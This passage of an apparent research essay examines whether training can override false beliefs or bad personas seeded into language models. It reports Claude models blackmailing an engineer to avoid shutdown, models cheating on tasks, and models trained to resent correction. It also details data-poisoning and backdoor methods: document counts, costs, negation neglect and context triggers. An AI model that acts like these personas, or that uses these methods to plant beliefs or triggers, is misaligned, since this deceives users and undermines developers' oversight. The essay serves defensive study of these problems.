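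The data also needs examples of real recalls by other manufacturers and real complaints about Dunmarrow. Without them, the model might learn from the corrections that Dunmarrow's products have no faults, or that pump makers never recall anything.

Conversations may not be the most efficient way to change a belief. When Slocum and colleagues implanted claims with synthetic conversations, these worked as well as documents only if the model trained on both the user's and the assistant's words. Training on the assistant's words alone, which is the usual practice, implanted the claims less well. Conversations still produced strong beliefs in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which the researchers could not train on plain documents through OpenAI's finetuning service.

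### Adding documents that state the truth

Most of the evidence that developers can train beliefs into a model comes from synthetic document finetuning. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, 2025) start with a detailed description of a world in which the claim they want the model to believe is true, and extract a list of key facts from it. For each fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it, plans specific documents, writes them, and revises them to remove inconsistencies. They then train the target model on these documents as if they were more pretraining text. For Dunmarrow, the documents might include trade reviews, maintenance guides and dealers' notes describing a pump that has stayed on sale without a recall. A developer would have to use only details it can confirm, because invented details could become new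 false beliefs.

Wang and colleagues measured belief in four ways. They gave the model multiple-choice questions about the claim, multiple-choice questions that offered both the true and the false version, and open-ended questions whose answers another model graded. In the strictest test, they showed the model full descriptions of both versions and asked which was more likely to be true. Finetuning Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 40,000 documents per claim implanted all but the most implausible claims. On the strictest test, belief was steadily lower for less plausible claims.

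Two of the researchers' other results are more directly relevant to overriding a seeded belief. They trained models on true news from after the models' knowledge cutoff, and synthetic documents taught the news about as well as the same number of tokens of real articles. In a separate experiment, they taught the model wrong information about four dangerous subjects that it already knew something about. When they later bypassed its refusals, it almost always gave the new, wrong information instead of what it had learned earlier. Overriding a seeded belief would be the same operation, except that true information would replace false.

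Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B and varied the number of training documents from 500 to 40,000. Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and less plausible claims needed more. Generating 40,000 documents cost about $80 per claim with one model and $16 with a cheaper one. For the more plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using a larger set.

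The variety of the documents had little effect on answers to direct questions about the claim but a large effect on answers about its consequences. A model trained on thousands of paraphrases of "Dunmarrow has never recalled a pump" would probably pass the developer's direct tests but fail on the insurer's question. Documents that cited credible people and institutions implanted beliefs about as well as documents that did not. If this holds for corrections too, a developer can't expect a few official statements to outweigh a large number of anonymous pages.

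Claims were easier to implant when the model already gave them a higher probability. On most of the tests, the probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions explained around 60% of the variation in success. A developer could make the same measurement for a correction. The claim that a small firm never had a recall doesn't conflict with a model's general knowledge, so that correction should be among the easier ones to implant, unless there were so many seeded pages that the model now gives the truth a low probability.

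Seeded pages may still counteract the correction if they remain in the data. *Layer of Truth* trained small models further on statements about 52 well-known facts and varied the share that were false. The models preferred the false answer in 5 to 9% of cases when 10% of the statements were false, and in 27 to 33% when half were. When at least 90% were false, the rate passed 55%. These models had already learned the true answers. A model with a seeded belief starts out favoring the false one, so an even mixture of true and false pages might well leave that preference in place. The models' preferences also tended to change abruptly after a long period with little movement, so a correction that seems to have failed halfway through training may need more steps.

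Heavy training on one subject can make a model bring it up in loosely related conversations, as Slocum and colleagues' models sometimes did. Mixing in ordinary web text reduced this, as did starting every document with a fixed marker that the model was not trained to predict. Without such precautions, a model corrected about Dunmarrow might mention the company to people who asked about garden hoses.

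Methods that take less effort give shallower corrections. A developer could put the truth in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. When Slocum and colleagues implanted claims this way, the models used them in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes models trained specifically to adopt facts given in their prompt, which did better than ordinary prompted models but still abandoned those facts under repeated push-back. Editing the relevant parameters directly did worse than prompting in Slocum and colleagues' tests, often changing one consequence of a claim and leaving the rest unchanged.

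For a seeded persona, the documents would describe how the assistant behaves. For example, a developer could counter the stories of assistants that resent correction by adding documents in which an assistant welcomes correction. Anthropic already trains Claude partly on synthetic documents that reflect its constitution, along with example answers and reinforcement learning, and reports that each of the three methods reduced misaligned behavior in test scenarios unlike the training data.

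### Denials that implant the claim

Labeling each seeded page as false and leaving it in the corpus mostly doesn't stop the model from learning the belief. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they also pointed out which parts were false. Both notices weakened belief in blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in plausible ones. The models could recognize the documents as false if asked about them, but did not use that knowledge when learning from them.

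In May 2026, researchers reported a stronger form of the effect, which they call negation neglect. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-meter gold medal at the 2024 Olympics, and generated documents presenting each as true. They then opened and closed each document with several sentences warning that the story was fabricated. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight model, answered as if the claims were true after training on different versions of the documents.

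| Training documents | Answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Present the claim as true | 92.4% |
| The same, with warnings that it is false | 88.6% |
| The same, with warnings and the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Deny the claim within the sentence ("did not win") | 0% and 7% (two claims tested) |

When the researchers put the documents with warnings in the model's prompt instead of training on them, the rate was only 15.3%. So the model could process the warnings correctly, but training on the documents didn't teach it to apply them.

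Part of the reason is that the training formula treats the warning as just more text to predict. The researchers found that a model can learn that the claim appears only after such warnings, but that this solution is unstable. When they trained a smaller model on documents with warnings and on 150 questions whose answers never affirmed the claim, the model kept rejecting it. When they removed the questions and continued training on the documents, the model's belief in the claim rose quickly. In preference training, by contrast, the formula itself puts a minus sign on the rejected answer, so the model doesn't have to infer from a label that the answer is bad.

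Adding fact-checks to the training data may therefore backfire if they quote a false story at length before rebutting it. A page that retells the Dunmarrow recall in detail and then calls it a hoax resembles the documents with warnings. If it also explains what really happened, it resembles the documents in the next row of the table, after which the model still affirmed the claims in about 40% of answers. Sentences such as "Dunmarrow has never recalled a pump" are much safer. Documents that describe the company's record without mentioning the story are safer still, because even a direct denial leaves the model with some association to the false claim. In the test that ended at 7%, the documents stated that an invented man was not a dentist. The model denied that he was one when asked an open question but still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a blank about his job.

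The older models that Qin and colleagues edited confused a fact with its negation even within a single sentence. This larger, newer model handled negation within a sentence well but failed when the claim and its denial were in separate sentences.

The effect extends to behavior in some, but not all, of the models the researchers tested. When they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on conversations in which an assistant misbehaves, it became misaligned about as often whether or not each conversation included a warning not to respond that way. A developer who wants to counter the persona that resents correction should still avoid training on examples of it labeled "do not do this."

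It isn't clear how far negation neglect applies to pretraining. Models learn that Sherlock Holmes is fictional, although many of the texts about him don't mention it. A full corpus contains other text that makes clear that such stories are fiction, whereas these experiments trained on thousands of documents about one claim. A targeted override also concentrates training on one claim, so the warning applies most clearly to the developer's own corrections.

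### Testing whether the correction worked

After training, the developer needs to test the model on new prompts, because it can pass on the ones it trained on and fail elsewhere. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs that one can check. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems but recognized it as false when it saw both versions side by side. A half-corrected model could likewise reject the recall when asked to judge it but still rely on it when estimating warranty costs.

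Testing in other languages is essential for a claim like Kuldoja's water. Wang and colleagues translated their tests into several languages and got roughly the same results as in English, which suggests that a belief supported by thousands of varied documents can carry over to other languages. *Layer of Truth*, which used much smaller models, found weaker transfer. Behavior can also differ between languages. *R1dacted* translated 10,030 English questions that DeepSeek-R1 had censored. The model censored nearly all of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. A developer that tested and corrected the model only in Farsi would have underestimated the problem and missed most of it.

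The correction should also hold when a user insists that the recall happened. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained often argued back when Claude 4 Sonnet challenged an implanted belief over four turns, so a correction implanted equally deeply should survive a stubborn user. The researchers also gave a reasoning model up to about 1,200 tokens to think critically about its answer. This had almost no effect, and the model changed sides while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. A developer therefore can't expect a model to reason its way out of a seeded belief without a correction.

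Looking inside the model can help, within limits. Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate true statements from false ones. These probes mostly classified implanted falsehoods as true. Other probes, trained specifically to catch implanted falsehoods, detected most of those left out of their training but missed the most plausible, including all the invented events from after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five from before it. An invented product recall is also an event of this kind, so a probe's failure to detect it would be weak evidence that the belief has gone.

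Finally, the developer has to check whether the correction survives later training. When Wang and colleagues finetuned models with implanted beliefs on unrelated mathematical reasoning, the beliefs did not weaken. A correction would presumably last just as well, but so would any seeded belief the developer has missed. Continued training on the seeded text is more dangerous to the correction, as the negation experiment showed when the researchers removed their 150 questions. If the data for the next model includes the same web pages, the developer will need to filter them out or include the correction again. Earlier tendencies can also return after harmless finetuning.

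If none of 100 independent answers mentions the recall, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate on prompts like those tested is below about 3%. With 10,000 answers and no mentions, the limit falls to about 0.03%. Neither limit applies to kinds of prompts that the developer didn't think to include.

### A list of 300 censored topics

In 2025 the AI search company Perplexity tried a targeted override on a much larger scale. DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, refused many questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, or answered them with official talking points. Perplexity post-trained a version of the model, *R1 1776*, to remove this censorship.

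Perplexity's method closely followed the steps above. According to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, human experts identified about 300 censored topics, and the company built a multilingual classifier to find user prompts about them. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports a total of 40,000 prompts. It adds that Perplexity found accurate, well-reasoned answers especially hard to obtain and has not disclosed where it got them.

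As far as anyone knows, this was not a case of seeding. Most of the censorship probably came from DeepSeek's own training of R1, since DeepSeek-V3, a model that contributed to R1, censored only about 13% of the 10,030 questions that *R1dacted* collected. Correcting the censorship was also easier than correcting most seeded content. The behavior was conspicuous, one instruction (answer the question) applied to every topic, and the experts could rely on long public experience of what the Chinese government censors, which has no equivalent for false stories about pump makers.

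Perplexity tested the resulting model, R1 1776, on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human annotators and model judges, and reported that its mathematics and reasoning were as good as before. *R1dacted*, an independent study, put 10,030 questions to R1 1776 and found that it censored none of them.

The same researchers also had the original R1 answer these questions, and had other models judge whether its answers or R1 1776's were more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original model's answer in 58% of comparisons, and o3 did so in 62.5%. For example, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of the Charter 08 manifesto, and GPT-4.1 judged both statements false. The judges can make mistakes, and we can't tell from the comparison whether Perplexity's training data caused the errors. But the original model had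 evidently learned a good deal about these subjects, and training it to answer freely did not guarantee that it would answer correctly.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched for topics that a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 still refused. The model showed little censorship until they quantized it, storing each parameter in 8 bits to save memory. It then gave refusals in line with Chinese government positions again. Quantization changes each parameter only slightly, so the unquantized model was probably still close to the old behavior. It is uncertain how much censorship this version had to begin with. *R1dacted* found that DeepSeek's own 70-billion-parameter model censored only 0.15% of the paper's test questions, but Rager and colleagues found clear signs of censorship in that model using a different search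 method.

Many people run open models in quantized form, so a correction that quantization undoes will not reach them. Perplexity knew what it was looking for and had tens of thousands of relevant prompts. That was enough to make the full model answer, but it did not ensure that the answers were accurate or that the correction would last after quantization.

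## Whether general alignment training corrects beliefs nobody identified

Perplexity's experts began with a list of topics. A developer that doesn't know its model contains seeded content has no such list, but it can still use general alignment training. Premise 3 is that such training does not reliably correct a seeded belief. The best reason to doubt this premise is that post-training may give a model a good character as a whole, which might replace a bad one that nobody noticed.

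### How a good character could displace a bad one

In the persona selection view of Marks and colleagues, post-training refines one of the many characters a model learned in pretraining. They predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would respond to the prompt that way. Training on the example should make the assistant more like that character in other ways too. In one case they discuss, a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds also began saying that the United States has 38 states. Someone who uses those names probably lives in the 19th century, when that number was once correct.

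This resembles updating odds by Bayes' rule. For two characters $A$ and $B$ that the assistant might turn out to be,

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, A)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, B)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the odds after pretraining, and the product runs over the post-training examples, each with a prompt $x_i$ and an answer $y_i$. An example counts against the seeded character only if the other character is more likely to give that answer. The table applies the formula to three pairs of characters using invented numbers.

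| Seeded character $A$ | Alternative $B$ | Odds of $A$ after pretraining | Effect of post-training examples | Odds of $A$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resents correction everywhere | Welcomes correction everywhere | 4 to 1 | Ten examples of accepting a correction, each twice as likely under $B$ | 1 to 256 |
| Resents correction only when working unattended as an agent | Welcomes correction everywhere | 4 to 1 | Any number of chat examples, equally likely under both | 4 to 1 |
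| Honest, and believes in the Dunmarrow recall | Honest, and does not believe in it | 9 to 1 | Any number of examples about other things, equally likely under both | 9 to 1 |

In the gradient account, many ordinary examples have sizable inner products with a general trait, all of the same sign, but hardly any have a sizable inner product with the recall of a particular seeded belief.

Real training does not follow Bayes' rule exactly, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior their view explains. But they have evidence that post-training reuses characters from pretraining instead of building a new one. When researchers strengthen the patterns of internal activity that represent sycophancy or secrecy as a model reads about people, the assistant shows the same behavior.

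Another of their examples suggests that a model can still play characters that post-training did not select. Someone started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". That goal is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and it is hard to imagine post-training rewarding it.

The mechanism might also weaken over time. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short summary of the same work, raises the possibility that longer and more intensive post-training will make models less like personas. Both a seeder's stories and a developer's efforts to build a good character would then matter less.

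### The argument that post-training outweighs web text

In 2025 the AI Futures Project answered critics who feared that its AI takeover scenarios would end up in training data and encourage the behavior they describe. The group argued that pretraining has only a minority influence on a model's values. Anthropic's Claude 4 models were trained on plenty of science fiction about machines that kill people, yet they mostly behaved like the helpful assistant Anthropic wanted. They also seemed to share the company's interest in animal rights, although most people who write on the web care less about it. Even unintended habits, such as flattering users, came more often from post-training rewards than from web text.

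The group also expected post-training for reasoning to grow from 1–10% of training computation to half by 2026. It thought post-training's influence on values would grow too, though it knew of no formal argument linking that influence to the share of computation.

These examples concern traits that come up constantly in conversation, so post-training had many chances to act on them. Extra computation has much less effect on rare content. For example, doubling a set of mathematics problems adds no questions about irrigation pumps.

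The essay's best evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained Claude on one of two sets of invented articles and blog posts. One set described Claude as constantly cheating to get high scores on its tasks, and the other described it as never cheating. On a hard task where cheating was tempting, the model trained on the first set cheated more. Every kind of post-training that dealt with the model's behavior then cut the cheating sharply, while training that taught only the format of answers left some of it. A slight, unexplained increase remained in one condition that trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

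If that training was as general as the essay suggests, it overrode beliefs it didn't target, which would refute the literal claim that post-training *cannot* override beliefs the developer doesn't know about. The AI Futures Project adds that finetuning makes such documents much more prominent than they would be in the middle of a pretraining corpus, so real seeding should have a weaker effect. But according to a footnote, that prominence might also make them easier to train away.

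One reader of the essay objected in a comment that a model may fall back on characters from pretraining in situations far enough outside what post-training covered. If so, the second row of the table would describe the typical outcome. To test this, researchers have to vary the text about AI that models are trained on, then give every model the same post-training.

### Models that read different stories about AI

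Tice and colleagues did this with their 6.9-billion-parameter models. In their test scenarios, the model chooses between a well-behaved action and one that would help an AI gain power, deceive its developers or avoid a shutdown. After pretraining, every model received the same supervised finetuning and the same direct preference optimization on about 270,000 answer pairs. The safety examples in this data mostly concerned misuse by people, such as toxic requests and jailbreaks. The post-training was general in the sense premise 3 requires, because nobody had designed it to counter the behavior in the tests.

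The researchers also varied when they added the extra documents to the training that comes before post-training. Some models got them throughout, some only in the last 9% (a stage often called midtraining), and some only in the final 1%. The table shows how often each model, after being told it was an AI, chose the misaligned action in scenarios the documents covered.

| Extra documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
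|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| AIs behaving badly, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| AIs behaving badly, last 9% | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| AIs behaving badly, final 1% | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| AIs behaving well, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| AIs behaving well, last 9% | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| AIs behaving well, final 1% | 0.9% | 14.4% |

Before post-training, the two models trained on documents about bad AIs late in training had misalignment rates 23 and 29 percentage points above the model with no extra documents. Post-training removed roughly three quarters of this added misalignment, leaving gaps of about 6 points. Without a system prompt, the gaps after post-training were about 10 points. General training therefore removed most, but not all, of a seeded persona without any data against it.

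The model trained throughout on documents about bad AIs is closer to what a seeder on the open web could achieve, because web pages are scattered through the whole corpus and developers choose late-stage data more carefully. It ended up better behaved than the model trained without extra documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. But the model's misalignment had already fallen sharply at the start of midtraining, while it was still being trained on those documents, and they have no clear explanation for that. Their budget allowed only one training run per condition, so chance may have played a part.

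The rows about well-behaved AIs are evidence against the idea that post-training selects a good character. The same training made all three of these models worse, in one case raising the rate from 1% to 14%. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the safety data, which covered misuse, and the tests, which covered loss of control. Post-training pulled models toward a middling level of misalignment, whether they started above or below it. A developer that checked only the late-seeded models would have concluded that its general training corrects bad personas, and would have missed that it also weakens good ones.

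More extensive post-training might work better. The researchers used Olmo 3's post-training recipe but left out its reinforcement learning stage. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, whose training included that stage, chose the misaligned action in 13.6% of the same scenarios. It was also pretrained on far more text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training.

Later harmless training did not bring the old behavior back. Tice and colleagues finetuned the post-trained models on another 1.86 million conversations of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and every model stayed roughly where post-training had left it. This contradicts earlier work predicting that models return to the tendencies they learned in pretraining. The result is mixed for seeding, since the extra training neither restored what general training had removed nor removed what it had missed.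 In the version of their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Tice and colleagues still conclude that post-training reduces the effects without eliminating them.

Their results also suggest that adding documents about well-behaved AIs could counter seeded text without developers having to find it. Adding these documents lowered the misalignment rate before post-training much more than removing AI-related documents, about 9% of the corpus, which lowered it only to 31%. It also helped in scenarios that no document covered, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

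However, the researchers had written these documents about the same broad kinds of risk as the tests. The benefit was much smaller when they tried less specific documents, public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* with friendly AI companions added. The good documents also didn't prevent misalignment after finetuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. All the models tested became broadly misaligned, including the one trained throughout on documents about well-behaved AIs.

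### The same documents in a more capable model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a similar experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After standard pretraining, the researchers trained one version on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs (around 340 million tokens), a second on as many about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. They left out safety training to avoid interfering with the comparison.

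The finished models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice scenarios, but the differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three models behaved better overall. The differences were smaller still in scenarios that the documents did not cover.

The pattern disappeared on tests that looked less like the documents. Seven chat tests measured, among other things, compliance with OpenAI's published rules, deception in conversations drawn from real ChatGPT traffic, and willingness to blackmail someone. The version that had read about good AIs and the version that had read about bad AIs scored about the same on five of them. Of the two, the version that had read about good AIs behaved better on the blackmail test but worse on a test of concern for human well-being. The agent tests measured secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible programming tasks.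 Averaged over these tests, the three versions did not differ significantly.

These results could mean that reasoning training overrode a persona without targeting it. The mathematics and coding problems used in that training contain nothing about how an AI should treat people. Yet models that had read opposite stories ended up behaving alike, and scores on all the chat tests except blackmail improved as reinforcement learning went on. If reasoning training removed a bad persona by accident, that would seriously weaken premise 3.

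But post-training can override a persona only if the model has adopted it. A multiple-choice question about a fictional AI resembles the documents much more closely than a programming task does. The model may have learned how such stories usually end without changing how it acts in other settings. If so, reinforcement learning had no persona to remove in those settings.

The comparison with the third version, which was not trained on documents about AI, favors this second explanation. Both of the other versions scored at least as well as the third on every chat test. If the bad stories had produced a bad character that reinforcement learning then weakened, the scores of the model trained on them should have risen toward the third version's from below, but they sometimes ended well above them. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the subject of alignment more salient to the model,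 regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. It also says that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that the extra training may have made the models better at recognizing tests.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare the versions on the same chat and agent tests before reasoning training. This is difficult because a model that has only been pretrained can barely do these tasks. On the scenarios close to the documents, where training on them clearly had an effect, some of the difference remained after all the reasoning training.

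In either case, the experiment is reassuring about seeding with stories about rogue AIs, which at this dose did not make a capable model behave worse in realistic settings. It provides much less evidence about what would happen to a persona the model had already adopted.

### Training on advice about ethical dilemmas

Anthropic's experience with the Claude 4 models is closer to that situation. In fictional tests, the models sometimes acted in seriously harmful ways, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in the company's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, while the tests had the model act as an agent with tools.

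Some researchers think that where safety training covers too little, a model reverts to what pretraining taught it to expect, and that Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story about an AI. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that the good character was tied to the name Claude and that the model could still play other characters.

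This is what a successful seeded persona would look like, except that nobody wrote those science fiction stories to corrupt Claude. A leading developer's general alignment training left the persona in place in one kind of situation until a test revealed it. The case supports both the reader's objection to the AI Futures Project and the careful form of premise 3, that general training is unreliable.

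Kutasov and colleagues' next experiment counts against the premise. They finetuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured its average rate of misbehavior across three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime).

| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned behavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
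| The same kind of situations, with answers that give better ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the user is tempted to break a rule or escape oversight, and the assistant only discusses what to do. The data contains no tools and no AI under threat, but training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much data built to resemble the tests.

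The model trained on advice also did best overall on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehavior, whereas training on situations like the tests did not reduce misalignment there. Anthropic had used such situations in training Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data, so the training had hidden the problem more than it had solved it.

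Choosing the right subject for the data was not enough by itself. Claude drafted an answer for each advice conversation, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution as closely as possible. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, misaligned behavior rose to 19%, almost as high as with no added data. According to Kutasov and colleagues, the model has to learn why an action is right, and examples of right actions often don't teach that. This fits the persona selection view, because many kinds of character would decline to blackmail someone on a given occasion, but only a few would give good reasons.

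Training on texts about the constitution, combined with fictional stories about admirable AIs, also worked. It cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. The fiction Tice and colleagues tried had done much less. The difference may come from model size, or from the way many of Anthropic's stories narrate a character's reasons and inner state. In a smaller Claude model, the improvement from constitutional documents and good example answers also persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

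This is partial evidence that training can correct a belief nobody has identified. The advice data did not resemble the failure, so it could have been written without knowing about the failure, and a seeded persona of the same kind would probably have faded too. But the researchers did know about the failure, and they chose among many datasets by testing for it. Without the blackmail scenarios, a developer would have had much more trouble telling the version of the advice data that left 19% misaligned behavior from the version that left 1%.

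### How often good conduct generalizes

Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies the internal workings of models, had spent part of the year investigating unwanted behavior, at a time when Claude and other AI systems had exploited real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

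The two assessments draw on different evidence. Kutasov and colleagues report controlled comparisons, but these cover older models and only a few measured failures, and they present the methods that worked best. Lindsey gives a general judgment in a statement of research priorities. The statement comes from a team whose work exposes it to failures, which could easily lead it to underestimate how often training succeeds.

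They also conflict less than they seem to. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the obvious approach barely worked even on the test it imitated, and an improved version did little on the separate audit. Their good results came from a few carefully refined datasets. The best alignment training could therefore generalize widely even if most alignment training doesn't. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action.

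When a developer doesn't know which beliefs were seeded, Lindsey's "often" matters more than the best case. Premise 3 requires only that general training be unreliable, and a method that usually works in narrow contexts is unreliable against a persona whose context nobody knows.

Other recent work shows how much it helps to know which failure to target, even when that failure is broad. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise post-training methods against ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. The best methods also reduced the targeted failure on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in long audit conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours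 each.

So a training target as vague as "deception" can be specific enough to correct a persona. A developer that has never heard of stories about assistants resenting correction could still measure how its model reacts to correction, because accepting correction is an obvious thing to want from an assistant. But every failure in this study had a benchmark, and no benchmark tests for beliefs about Dunmarrow's pumps.

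### Why honesty training does not expose a false fact

Honesty training teaches a model not to assert what it believes is false, but it gives the model no evidence that a particular claim, such as that an irrigation pump was recalled, is wrong. If Slocum and colleagues are right that models often represent implanted falsehoods much as they represent truths, a model that repeats such a claim often isn't lying, so training it not to lie wouldn't stop it. A more honest model might even mention the recall more often, because an honest adviser warns customers about safety problems.

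Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data of language models, and the models still favored the planted answers to factual comparisons after clean training for helpfulness and safety.

Kutasov and colleagues taught models the constitution either through documents or through conversations in which the assistant answered questions about it. Models trained on documents did better on every test of factual recall, but the two formats were closer on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that models mostly acquire knowledge from documents in pretraining and learn how to use it from conversations. Training on conversations may also teach a model that the assistant makes up answers about the subject. General alignment training that consists mostly of conversations is therefore better suited to changing how a model behaves than what it knows.

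General training can teach caution as well as honesty. A model that expresses doubt about every obscure claim, or looks it up before repeating it, would do less harm with the Dunmarrow story even if the developer had never heard of that story. Teaching this caution is probably the most useful thing a developer can do about seeded claims it hasn't identified, but it has drawbacks. Suppose the model has learned 1,000 obscure claims about small manufacturers, and 5 of them are seeded. If it can't tell which 5, it has to hedge on 995 true claims to weaken the false ones. If it hedges only where it is unsure, it may not doubt a story that appeared consistently on many seeded pages. Looking the story up helps only if the search finds more reliable sources than the seeded pages.

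Some false beliefs are partly a matter of persona, because they reveal something about whoever holds them. The belief that a secret society controls the weather suggests a credulous speaker, and a slur presented as a statistic suggests a prejudiced one. In the case of the archaic bird names, a change of character also changed a stated fact. Training a model to be careful and fair should therefore somewhat weaken its belief in conspiracy theories and bigoted claims, including ones the developer has never seen. The persona selection view predicts this, but the prediction still needs to be tested directly on seeded claims.

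Claims about AI systems themselves are another mixed case. "Claude cheats on its tasks" is a factual claim, but a model that believes it is Claude may also act on it. Post-training might stop the cheating without changing the model's belief in the claim. Kutasov and colleagues saw a related split even in Claude Opus 4.5, which gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes itself.

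Premise 3 is therefore weak for a persona that appears in many ordinary situations, because post-training has many chances to act against it and the developer can notice it without knowing about the stories behind it. The premise holds much better for an isolated factual belief that people of any character might hold, such as the Dunmarrow recall. It also holds for a persona confined to situations missing from the training data, as Anthropic found when its conversational safety training didn't carry over to agents. A developer with limited resources for detection should therefore probably worry less about stories of rogue AIs than about dull, plausible claims on subjects that few people check.

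## Seeded behavior that appears only in certain contexts

Seeded content that takes effect only when a trigger is present is especially hard to override, because ordinary training prompts never elicit it, so post-training has nothing to correct. The model thatspreads false warnings about Kuldoja's tap water does so when prompted in Estonian, but on English prompts it behaves exactly like a model without the false belief.

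Ordinary testing can miss the behavior for the same reason. If the trigger appears in one of every 10,000 prompts, a test with 5,000 prompts has about a 61% chance of missing it. If the trigger appears once, the developer sees one odd answer among 5,000, which looks like a random mistake.

### Rare triggers and ordinary ones

Most experiments on backdoors use a trigger that nobody would type by accident, such as a random string or an odd sequence of words. Researchers can then easily compare the model's behavior with and without the trigger. Such a backdoor does little harm until someone who knows the trigger uses it, for example by hiding it in a web page that an agent will read.

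An ordinary trigger is something that users mention or use anyway, such as a topic, a language, a kind of document or, in Hu and colleagues' experiment, a common type of file path. The behavior it sets off can harm people without further effort from the seeder. Seeders can also create an ordinary trigger by accident, as in the Kuldoja example.

Post-training data is more likely to contain an ordinary trigger by chance, but a combination of features is often needed to trigger a belief. Suppose one post-training conversation in 2,000 is in Estonian, and one in 100,000 is about whether a town's tap water is safe. A set of 2 million conversations would contain about 1,000 in Estonian and 20 about tap water. If language and subject are independent, the expected number of Estonian conversations about tap water is 0.01, and the expected number about Kuldoja's tap water is lower still.

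### Misbehavior that returns near its source

Finetuning can easily create triggers that nobody designed. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the other recipes were safe. They then asked the models eight general questions, each in a standard version and in a version that mentioned fish or the sea. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave a misaligned answer to three of these questions after training on a dataset in which 20% of the recipes were harmful.

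| Question | Standard version | Sea-themed version |
|---|---|---|
| How to make money quickly | 0% | 4.3% |
| Which historical figures to invite to a dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |
| What to do when bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |

None of these questions asks for a recipe, so the model had learned more than a habit of poisoning fish dishes. It had also learned to behave badly only in settings that resembled the harmful examples. A developer who used only the standard questions would have found nothing wrong. The model also matched the original GPT-4o on a standard truthfulness test.

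Training on insecure code had a larger effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of 20% insecure code examples and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models general questions, with or without a system prompt telling them to format their answers as Python text. With that prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2% of the time. Without it, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1%, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code.

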